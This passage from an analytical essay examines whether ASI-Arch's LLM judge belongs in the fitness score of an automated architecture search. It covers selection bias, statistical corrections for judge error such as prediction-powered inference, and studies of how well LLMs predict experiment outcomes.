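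The benefit of rewarding novelty is doubtful too. Xu and colleagues had an LLM trace the components of each architecture to the research literature, the system's earlier experiments or original ideas. Original ideas accounted for 6.6% of the components in the 105 successful architectures and 10.4% in the rest. The successful designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which were already well tested. A novelty bonus could still help a search explore, but these figures are no evidence that more original designs do better.

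At the top of the judge's scale, Gated DeltaNet is fixed five points above DeltaNet, a gap the measurements don't support. Gated DeltaNet has a slightly higher benchmark average at 20 million parameters and a clearer lead at 340 million (42.10 against 41.16). But at 1.3 billion, it averages 50.46 over all 14 accuracy benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. BoolQ explains most of this deficit, though DeltaNet stays 0.12 points ahead without it. The anchors may still be in the right order as judgements of design.

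### The judge's growing influence

One judge point adds 0.111 to the raw total at every stage of the search, while further improvements in loss add less and less as the sigmoid flattens. The table shows how much more a candidate must improve its loss to match the gain from one judge point, assuming a slope of k = 20.

| Loss already below DeltaNet's by | Further reduction equal to one judge point |
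|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 3% | 2.7 percentage points |
| 6% | 3.9 percentage points |
| 8% | 6.0 percentage points |

A candidate whose loss is already 8% below DeltaNet's would have to reach 14% below to match one extra point from the judge. The system's cut-off is 10%, so no permitted improvement in loss would be enough. None of the surviving architectures had reached 8%, as the lowest small-scale loss among them is about 6% below DeltaNet's.

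Xu and colleagues intended this shift. They saw fitness begin to level off after about 900 experiments, and they expected the judge's growing influence to steer the search towards more refined and varied designs. The objection is that the judge is the least tested part of the score, and it gains influence when the remaining candidates are hardest to tell apart.

The designers cite the judge's own scores, which kept rising throughout the run, as evidence of refinement. But the fitness curves track the 50 best candidates so far, and a high judge score helps a candidate enter that group, so the group's average judge score would rise even if the judge scored at random. Suppose the three fitness terms are independent, vary by the same amount and follow normal distributions. The best 50 of the first 200 candidates would then have judge scores about 0.7 standard deviations above the average for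 all candidates, and the best 50 of 1,773 would be about 1.3 above it. To show real refinement, the designers would need scores from people or from another judge that played no part in the selection.

The judge's influence also makes small differences in total score hard to interpret. The best totals in the two reruns differ by 0.085, less than one judge point. In another test, GPT-5.5 with Deep Research assembled the literature that guides the search, in place of the human-curated collection. The best total was 2.550. This exceeded the best total in the matching rerun by 0.034, less than a third of a judge point. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference comes from loss, benchmarks or the judge's opinion.

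### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues report no search without the judge's term, but they do compare ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving programs. Both systems used the same LLM to propose designs and had 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a valid result in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve. Its best loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's and its best benchmark average 9.2% above, while OpenEvolve's were 0.9% below and 6.2% above. The two systems differ in far more than the judge, so the comparison is little evidence of the judge's value. It does give some support to ranking by measured results, because the two systems' own scores were not comparable and Xu and colleagues used loss and benchmark accuracy instead to decide which system did better.

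Xu and colleagues removed parts of the *ASI-Evolve* system one at a time, but they did not remove the judge, so these experiments do not show whether it helps. They took out the Analyzer in one set of runs and the literature in another, both on circle packing, and found that each part helped.

The missing experiment would need only modest compute by the project's standards. The main search used about 10,000 GPU hours for 1,773 experiments, so a run of 120 would take roughly 700 GPU hours, and the group has already done three runs of that length. The group could also recalculate the fitness of all 1,773 saved candidates without the judge's term and see how many of the top ten change. This would require no training, but it couldn't show which designs a different set of parents would have produced.

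### Selecting on a flawed score

A search that picks the highest score out of many also tends to pick a large error. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, that the two are independent and that both follow normal distributions. If t is the variance of true quality among the candidates and e is the variance of the errors, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is due to error is

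e / (e + t)

Searching more candidates finds a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. If the judge's errors and the candidates' true quality each have a standard deviation of one point, half of the winner's lead over the average is error, because the two variances are equal. With 20 candidates, the winner would typically score about 2.6 points above average, with 1.3 of those points due to error. With 1,773 candidates, it would score about 4.8 points above average, with 2.4 due to error.

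The formula applies equally to ASI-Arch's noisy small-scale benchmark scores, so the case for ranking by measurements alone depends on what happens to each kind of error afterwards.

Adding questions or repeating training runs reduces the noise in a measurement, but having a judge score the same design repeatedly reduces only part of its error. Suppose that, of the error variance of 1 in the example, 0.4 is noise and 0.6 comes from a bias towards some designs, such as those with elaborate routers. Averaging ten scores cuts the noise to 0.04 but leaves the bias unchanged, so error still makes up 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of the winner's lead. A bias that raised every score equally wouldn't change the order.

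Biases also pass from parent to child more easily than luck does. Children get new training runs, so the luck that helped a parent get selected usually disappears. But they will probably have routers similar to their parent's, so if the judge overrated the parent's router, it will probably overrate theirs too. Benchmarks can also introduce bias, because a search that uses the same 500 questions throughout can gradually favour designs that happen to suit those questions, though a fresh set of questions would reveal this.

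### What later tests can correct

Supporters of the judge can reply that ASI-Arch retrains promising designs at larger sizes rather than relying on small-scale scores alone. At 340 million parameters, it also runs a strict causality check, which changes later tokens in a text and confirms that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. Finally, it tests the finalists on six benchmarks that were not used in the search.

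The causality check addresses the worry about leaked tokens well, but it weakens the case for the LLM judge, because a program can detect the flaw without the judge. Running the check on small models too would catch designs with this flaw before they could become parents.

On average, the five finalists also beat DeltaNet on the unseen benchmarks, by 0.29 points compared with 0.77 on those used in the search. The smaller gain suggests that some of the original lead was specific to the search benchmarks, though the two sets also differ in content. One finalist, PathGateFusionNet, scored slightly below DeltaNet on the unseen set (44.63 against 44.74). Still, the results make it unlikely that the search merely found designs that its LLM judge rated highly.

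However, later tests can only expose poor designs that the judge overrated, not recover good ones that it underrated. About 1,200 of the 1,350 candidates that passed the small-scale gate never went on to the larger size, and nobody knows which of them would have done well there. The tests also can't show what the search would have found if it had chosen other parents. The judge may have influenced the later stages too, since Xu and colleagues include its evaluation in their final ranking of models, along with loss and benchmark results.

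The best evidence against relying only on measurements comes from another experiment by the same group. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu and colleagues searched for ways to clean training text. In each round, an LLM compared 50 documents before and after cleaning and scored the results from 1 to 10, and these scores guided the search. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the cleaned text then averaged 44.13 on benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the uncleaned text and 41.20 for text cleaned with less refined strategies. The LLM was reading documents rather than predicting how a new architecture would perform, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ASI-Arch. But the scores led to a cleaning method whose benefit independent measurements later confirmed, and a rule against all judge scores would have ruled out that search.

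## The case for using a judge only after checking it against trusted results

A third position is that researchers can estimate an LLM judge's error and remove it. They collect reference labels for a small sample of items, compare the labels with the judge's verdicts on those items, and use the difference to correct the judge's results on everything else. A screening test for a disease can similarly be wrong about many patients and still give a good estimate of how common the disease is, as long as someone has measured how often it errs in each direction.

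On this view, an LLM judge may be informative, but nobody should assume so before checking it against trusted results, because judges vary too much. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLMs judge nine models. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

### Correcting for two error rates

The older of two common corrections comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It needs two figures, which researchers estimate from the labelled items. Sensitivity is the share of a candidate's true wins that the judge also calls wins, and specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge also calls losses. The win rate the judge reports is then

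observed = true · sensitivity + (1 − true) · (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a win rate of 60%, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%. In 100 comparisons, the judge would correctly identify 45 of the candidate's 50 wins and mistake 15 of its 50 losses for wins, which gives the reported total of 60.

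The size of the error depends on the candidate's true win rate. With this judge, a candidate that truly wins 10% of the time would score 36%, and one that wins 90% would score 84%. The judge overestimates win rates below 75%, underestimates those above, and shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 6. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is as likely to report a win after a real loss as after a real win, so no formula can recover the true win rate from its verdicts.

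Lee and colleagues extend the method to scales with more than two levels by estimating how often each true level receives each score. In a simulation with six levels, a judge that avoided the extremes put about 312 items in a category that really held 250, and the correction brought the count down to about 265. However, the number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of levels, and a scale from 1 to 10, like the one in ASI-Arch, has 90.

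### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled items + mean of (label − verdict) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge's verdicts give a model a win rate of 0.60 on thousands of unlabelled comparisons. On a few hundred labelled comparisons, the win rate is 0.61 by the judge's verdicts and 0.52 by human labels. The corrected estimate is then 0.60 + (0.52 − 0.61) = 0.51. The method also works with numerical scores if the labels use the same scale.

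Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a refinement that takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain mean of the labels. The best weight for this estimate depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the labels. It is zero when the judge is uninformative, so with the right weight the result is never less precise than the labels alone.

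### Carrying the uncertainty through

A corrected score inherits uncertainty from the unlabelled items and from the labels. For prediction-powered inference with N unlabelled and n labelled items,

variance = Var(verdict)/N + Var(verdict − label)/n

More verdicts from the judge can make the first term arbitrarily small, but only more labels reduce the second. The misclassification correction has similar terms for the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, but it divides their sum by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². In the 60% example that divisor is 0.36, which makes the margin of error two thirds wider than it would be without the division.

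The table applies these formulas to the example, with 200 labels (half of them true wins) and an unlimited number of verdicts. The true win rate is 50%.

| Method | Centre of the estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | 60% | almost none |
| Labels alone, no judge | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Misclassification correction | 50% | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.0 points |
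| The same with the best weight | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The raw rate looks the most precise, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals built around raw rates almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The misclassification correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and averaging the labels. When the true rate is near 50% and the judge's error rates are equal in both directions, the judge must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and none was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

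They say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is for a case in which the judge reports 30% and the correction turns this into a true rate of zero, so the interval can only extend upward. The 60% example would need about 640 labels.

### When the labelled items differ from the rest

Researchers often reuse old labels, and the old comparisons may have contained more wins than the new ones. This difference breaks prediction-powered inference even if the judge behaves exactly as before. A labelled set with a true win rate of 75% would show an average gap of zero, because the judge's errors cancel at that rate, and the corrected estimate would stay at 60%. A labelled set with a true win rate of 25% would show a gap of −20 points and lower the estimate to 40%.

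The misclassification correction returns 50% in both cases because it uses only the judge's accuracy on wins and its accuracy on losses. This is Lee and colleagues' main reason for preferring it despite the wider intervals. But the correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the labelled answers and the new ones. For example, the labelled answers might be short and the new ones long, with the judge's specificity dropping from 0.7 to 0.6 on long answers. The judge would then report 65% for the same candidate, and the correction would give 58% instead of 50%.

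One remedy, which Lee and colleagues suggest as future work, is to estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers and combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of items. However, each group needs its own labels.

Correcting a judge for a suspected bias without checking for that bias in trusted results can make its ranking worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the share of the two best answers that a ranking recovered was 58% before correcting for length and 52% after, because the trusted ranking also favoured longer answers. The human labels also limit what any correction can achieve, because a corrected judge reproduces the average human vote, including its flaws.

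### From corrected scores to a ranking

A correction that uses the same error rates for every candidate can't change their order, because a higher observed rate always gives a higher corrected one. It can correct the size of the gaps between candidates but not the judge's ranking mistakes.

Correcting both candidates' scores with the same error rates can even make a wrong ranking look more convincing. For example, candidate A might truly win 50% of its comparisons while the judge, with the error rates above, reports 60%. Candidate B truly wins 55%, but the judge favours its style less, recognises only 85% of its wins and 80% of its losses, and so reports 56%. This puts B 4 points behind A. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 43% for B, which widens the gap to 7 points.

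Researchers have to estimate the judge's errors separately for each candidate to correct the ranking. Lee and colleagues did this for six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human votes for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. The bias shrank for all six models, and with some other judges the correction also brought the ranking closer to the human one. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. The method also needs many labels, such as 10,000 for a pool of 50 candidates at 200 labels each.

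*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) proposes reporting rules to address these problems. Researchers should state whether a score is corrected and by which method, how many labels it used, and whether the candidate models shared a calibration. They should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and check whether its accuracy differs between the models they compare. If it does, a shared calibration is hard to defend. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

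Estimating the difference between two candidates directly is often more precise than correcting each score and subtracting one from the other. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for the direct estimate, but the weights change from pair to pair, so A can come out ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that a corrected judge often can't replace most of the human labelling. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best possible correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

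An uncorrected judge is unsafe even if it has a high agreement rate. If all we know is that a judge agrees with the labels 85% of the time, its score for any one model could be off by 15 points in either direction, so only models more than 30 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly. A judge's errors can also put the worse model first. Suppose an LLM answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers are used as the key. Model A gets 85 right and model B gets 90, and both are right wherever the LLM is. Model A shares 15 of the LLM's 20 mistakes, so it scores 95% against this key, while B shares only 10 and scores 90%.

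Random errors do far less damage. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, it ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are both yes or no.
- The labelled items are a random sample of the items that matter.
- The correction is unbiased and looks only at labels and verdicts, without modelling the prompts.
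- The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best weighted version of prediction-powered inference makes each trusted label as useful as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method does better. Doubling the value of a label therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71.

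The rest of the argument shows that a weak judge can't reach a higher correlation than that. Turn each verdict into a calibrated probability r that the answer is right, meaning that of all the answers given 0.7, 70% really are right. The average squared error of these probabilities is the mean of r(1 − r). Someone who guessed "right" with probability r and "wrong" otherwise would be mistaken with probability 2r(1 − r), exactly twice as much. Now let b be the model's accuracy. A judge that meets the fourth assumption leaves this guesser mistaken at least as often as the model, which is 1 − b of the time, so the squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. The labels have a variance of b(1 − b), and 1 − ρ² is the share of that variance the judge leaves unexplained:

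1 − ρ² ≥ [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

Each label is then worth at most 2b labels, where b is the fraction the model gets right, so it is never worth more than two. For a model that gets 80% right, the limit is 1.6.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts are correct on 90.5% of items but contain no information about which answers are right.

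In experiments on MMLU with leading models of 2024, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain was close to two for some models but below two for all of them. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability increased the gain slightly.

The fourth assumption fits exams better than contests. A middling candidate wins about half of its comparisons, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the proof doesn't cover this case. The gain is still modest. If the judge is right 85% of the time, whether the candidate won or lost, each label is worth 1.96 labels used without the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can do better, because the ceiling rises from two to four. A judge may be that much more accurate where checking an answer is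 much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

### AutoEval and Metric Match

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, has that much data. On 30 July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before people have voted on them. AutoEval uses a reward model, a model trained to give each answer a number, instead of a prompted LLM judge. Arena trained it on millions of human votes and reports that the text version predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5.

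To score a new model, the system samples real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that the new model's answer wins. These probabilities count as votes alongside the human votes for other models, and the usual ranking method then ranks all the models from the combined votes.

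Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. When the gap is below 5 points, human votes can't separate the models either.

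Testing on later models is the right kind of check because AutoEval has to score new models. Arena calls the ratings calibrated, but it describes neither of the corrections above. It relies on the test, labels scores as provisional, and updates them once enough people have voted. That works for a public leaderboard, where an early mistake lasts only until the votes come in. Arena also notes that voters' preferences drift and that differences between models are getting subtler, so a reward model that passed in April may need another test later.

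Researchers without millions of votes have to choose which items people will label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) present a way to do this for a narrower task, estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. Their method has other LLMs score every item and calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows, and people label only the subset where this correlation is closest to its value for the full set.

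Metric Match does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but its overall error is smaller, which is a reasonable trade when labels are few. Across 15 datasets and four correlation measures, its average error was 18.7% lower than that of random selection, and it needed about a third fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage was smaller for deciding whether a judge clears a set threshold, where it did better than random selection in 65% of comparisons. The other LLMs influence only which items people label, so the final figure still comes from human labels. If those LLMs predict human opinion poorly, the method loses most of its advantage.

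### Full-scale runs as reference labels

None of this work involved judges of model designs, so applying it to architecture search, as the following paragraphs do, is an inference. In architecture search, the natural reference label is the result of a full-scale training run.

The formulas don't transfer directly, because they correct an average over many items. A chatbot gives thousands of answers, so people can label some and use them to correct the judge on the rest. An architecture has one judge score and one full-scale result, and once the result is in, nobody needs the score. What full-scale runs can establish is how judge scores relate to results across many designs. A search team could train a sample of candidates at full size and fit

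full-scale gain = a + b · (loss gain) + c · (benchmark gain) + d · (judge score)

where the gains on the right come from the small runs. The judge should stay in the fitness score only if including it improves predictions for designs left out of the fit, and its weight should come from d instead of being fixed at a third. This also deals with double counting. If the judge only repeats the loss and benchmark scores in its prompt, d will be close to zero.

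The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. The 150 or so candidates that ASI-Arch retrained don't qualify, because the judge's score had helped to select them. It would be better to retrain the favourites and a random tenth of the other candidates, then count each candidate from that tenth ten times in the analysis.

A small sample gives only a rough answer, even if it is fair. With 30 runs, the correlation between judge scores and results has to exceed about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, and with 150 runs, about 0.16. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens takes nearly 1,000 times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's small runs, so most groups can't do 150 runs at that size. They could instead use models with 340 million parameters, which need less computation, and do a handful of larger runs to test how well the smaller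 ones predict the final order.

Prediction-powered inference could still help with questions about groups of designs, such as whether those with several parallel paths do better on average at full scale. How much it helps again depends on how strongly judge scores correlate with full-scale results. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 full runs combined with judge scores give about as much precision as 110 runs alone, and at 0.5 about as much as 133. A small-scale loss or benchmark score could replace the judge score, and the full runs would show which of the three predicts full-scale results best.

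A check made early in the search may not hold later, because the early designs are close to DeltaNet and the later ones will include more of the features the judge overrates. This would change the judge's error rates, and neither correction works when those change. The team would have to set aside some full-scale runs for each stage of the search and refit the weights as the designs change.

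## Can an LLM tell a good design from a poor one?

A judge's score can predict how well a design will perform after full-scale training, estimate a property that a program could measure (such as speed or parameter count), or express a value with no agreed test (such as elegance or novelty). ASI-Arch's judge rates properties and values, but the search then uses the score to choose designs that should perform well. Evidence that a judge does one of these tasks well doesn't show that it does the others well.

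ASI-Arch's individual judge scores are not public, so the evidence on how well LLMs judge designs comes from groups that asked them to predict the results of other machine learning experiments. Any conclusion about ASI-Arch's judge is an inference from those findings.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results and asked language models which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of pairs, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs, it was right on 77%.

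Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. They describe the untrained result as no better than random guessing, but guessing separately for each order would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 75% of pairs, it was right on 69% of those. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better knowledge of which methods work.

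They also compared the fine-tuned system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. On 45 pairs, the researchers' majority vote was right 22 times (48.9%) and the system 29 times (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached 60%. With so few pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline, the system was right 21 times. This is the cleanest test, because the results could not have been in any training data. However, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

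Newer models do better, even without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), LLMs proposed and carried out changes to working solutions for eight small tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Five LLMs then read the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real changes. R² is the squared correlation, so 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, scored 69% and 0.13.

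If predictions and outcomes follow normal distributions, the idea that an LLM ranks highest beats the average idea by, on average, √R² of the best idea's lead. That share is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. It would probably be lower in a search, where every candidate is an attempt at improvement. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, which spread the outcomes widely. If the outcomes had half the spread and the prediction errors stayed the same size, R² for Opus 5.5 would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19, and its share from 70% to 44%.

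Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. It predicted that making the dog-breed classifier's regularization (a penalty on large weights) ten times stronger would clearly worsen the score, but the score clearly improved. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent mistakes are due to noise in the outcomes.

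### Predictions about architectures

The most relevant test for architecture search, *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives less encouraging results. It has 500 questions, each with an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it. The LLM has to pick the recipe with the best final result. In some questions the recipes differ only in architecture, in others only in the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), and in the rest they can differ in both.

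| Model | Architecture only | Optimizer only | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 87% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 86% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GPT-6 Astra's 38% on the 170 architecture questions is within sampling error of guessing, and the much older GPT-4o did better. Ren and colleagues suggest treating a model as if it knew the answer to a share a of the questions and guessed on the rest, so that with k choices

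accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

By this formula, Opus 5 knew the answer to about 42% of the architecture questions and GPT-6 Astra to about 7%.

The questions were also easy in one respect, because they excluded the close comparisons that a search mostly has to decide. Ren and colleagues trained every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every rival's best run. They call LLMs "sub-human" on architecture because their best human participant scored 64%, but that person was the best of ten and answered only 22 architecture questions.

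In a further test, the three recipes stayed the same but the dataset changed so that a different recipe won. Across 25 such pairs of questions, the LLMs picked the same recipe for both datasets 76% to 100% of the time. An LLM that ignored the dataset could score at most 50%, and the best model scored 52%. The LLMs seem to apply general preferences about recipes instead of working out which one suits the dataset. ASI-Arch trains all its candidates on the same text, but a judge with fixed preferences would also miss changes in how designs rank at different model sizes.

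A simple statistical model did nearly as well as the best LLMs. Ren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 87 facts about each question, such as the learning rate and the network's width, and it was right 74.2% of the time. It had the advantage of training on similar questions with known answers. A search that has already run hundreds of experiments can train such a model on its own results, so its designers should compare an LLM judge with that model as well as with chance.

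### What the judge adds to the results it has seen

All of these LLMs made their predictions before the candidate design was trained, whereas ASI-Arch's judge scores a design after a small training run. The judge has more information, so the test is whether its score adds anything to that run's loss and benchmark results.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, uses two reference points that would suit such a test. The first is the error of a naive baseline, which predicts that the next experiment will equal the best score so far. This error is 0.561. The second is the error that is unavoidable because results vary from run to run, which is about 0.211, based on repeating 24 experiments nine times each. A useful predictor's error must fall between these values. For ASI-Arch, the naive baseline would be a prediction from the small run's measurements.

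*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether 14 LLMs can predict the course of training runs. One version of its prompt contains the training curve, and another adds the run's configuration. The same comparison in an architecture search would isolate the value of reading the design, with the second version including the candidate's code. If this did not improve predictions of full-scale results, the judge would be getting all its useful information from the curve.

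### Ratings before and after the work is done

Expert ratings of an idea can change a lot once someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to implement ideas about language processing. An LLM agent had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Each idea took 103 hours to implement on average. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier ratings of the written ideas.

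| Rating | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The LLM's ideas were initially rated 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness, but ended 0.66 points lower. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but ratings fell significantly more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. Initial and final ratings were mostly weakly correlated, and for the LLM's ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative.

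The raters were people, so the study doesn't directly measure how well an LLM judges designs. But an LLM proposes every candidate in ASI-Arch, and if LLM proposals tend to look better on paper than they turn out to be, an LLM judge that reads them could overrate them too. ASI-Arch reduces this risk by training each design before judging it, though a design could still look good on paper and in a small run, then disappoint at full size.

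### Properties that a program can measure

The designers could validate efficiency ratings by calculating Kendall's tau between the ratings and the candidates' measured speed and memory use. But if tau were high, the ratings would be redundant, because the designers would already have the measurements. The judge could save compute only by rating efficiency before the run, to filter out inefficient candidates. ASI-Arch's finalists were slow and used a lot of memory, which is a reason to use the measurements.

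Complexity has no single measure, but parameter count, the number of parallel paths and code length are all reasonable ones. Xu and colleagues tracked parameter counts and found that most candidates stayed in the lower ranges throughout the search. One could compare a judge's complexity ratings with such counts, or with ratings by engineers who maintain the code.

An accurate complexity rating may still be useless for predicting performance. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tests this on 18,438 pairs of machine learning solutions. An LLM rated the complexity of each solution's code, model and data processing from 1 to 10. Choosing the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time, so choosing the simpler one would have been no better than chance either. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, asked directly which solution would win, did better by more than 10%. Anyone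 designing a search that rewards simplicity for other reasons should say so and make the weight explicit.

### Novelty, elegance and influence

Novelty is partly factual, because a literature search can show whether someone has already published a design. How much credit a design deserves for being unusual is a value judgement. Even experts' ratings are unstable. In Si and colleagues' study, the novelty rating of the LLM's ideas fell by a full point after researchers implemented them, although the researchers could not change the core method.

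A direct check of the judge's elegance scores can show only whether they match the ratings of experienced architects who rate the designs without seeing those scores. If they match, the judge has captured the architects' taste. A separate experiment could test whether that taste helps a search. The designers could take parent designs with equal loss and benchmark scores, half of them rated elegant or novel and half not, give each parent the same number of children, and compare the children at a larger scale.

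Some researchers train judges to predict citations as a substitute for scientific value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predict which had more citations. They built 720,341 pairs for the training. Their best judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. On computer science papers, GPT-5.4 led by 87.5% to 83.5%. The trained judge was right on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the training period. It also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs from a machine learning conference.

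This is good evidence that LLMs can learn what a research community values, but citations don't measure performance. A paper can be highly cited because its topic is fashionable, its code is easy to use or it came out early. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge chose a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that such algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to predict more citations, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm works better than its rivals. Abstracts also usually report a paper's main results, so the judge is not predicting the outcome of an experiment.

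Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an LLM that proposes research ideas. A panel of three other LLMs preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the reward, the figure was still 73.0%. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out the ideas. The result shows that training against one LLM's judgements produces ideas that other LLMs prefer, but the fall in ratings that Si and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that those ideas would work.

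### The same search with and without the judge

Predictive accuracy alone can't settle whether a judge belongs in the fitness score, because each choice of parent changes which designs come next. The decisive experiment is the one missing from ASI-Arch, the same search with and without the judge's term at equal compute, compared at large scale. A third version would help explain any difference:

- Fitness is the average of loss, benchmarks and the judge score, as in ASI-Arch.
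- Fitness is the average of loss and benchmarks.
- Fitness has three terms again, but each candidate gets the judge score of a randomly chosen earlier candidate.

The random version is needed because adding a judge's score can help even if the score contains no information. Adding it reduces the influence of the measured results, so the search explores more widely. If real and random judge scores do equally well, and both beat measurements alone, the designers could get the same benefit from a random number.

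Each search has to start from the beginning, because early choices shape the late results. Xu and colleagues found that about 78% of the successful designs from after the 900th experiment had parents from the first 900. The judge also has to be removed from the gate and the final ranking. All three versions should choose finalists by the same rule, based on measurements. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the judge's effect on the search with its effect on the final selection.

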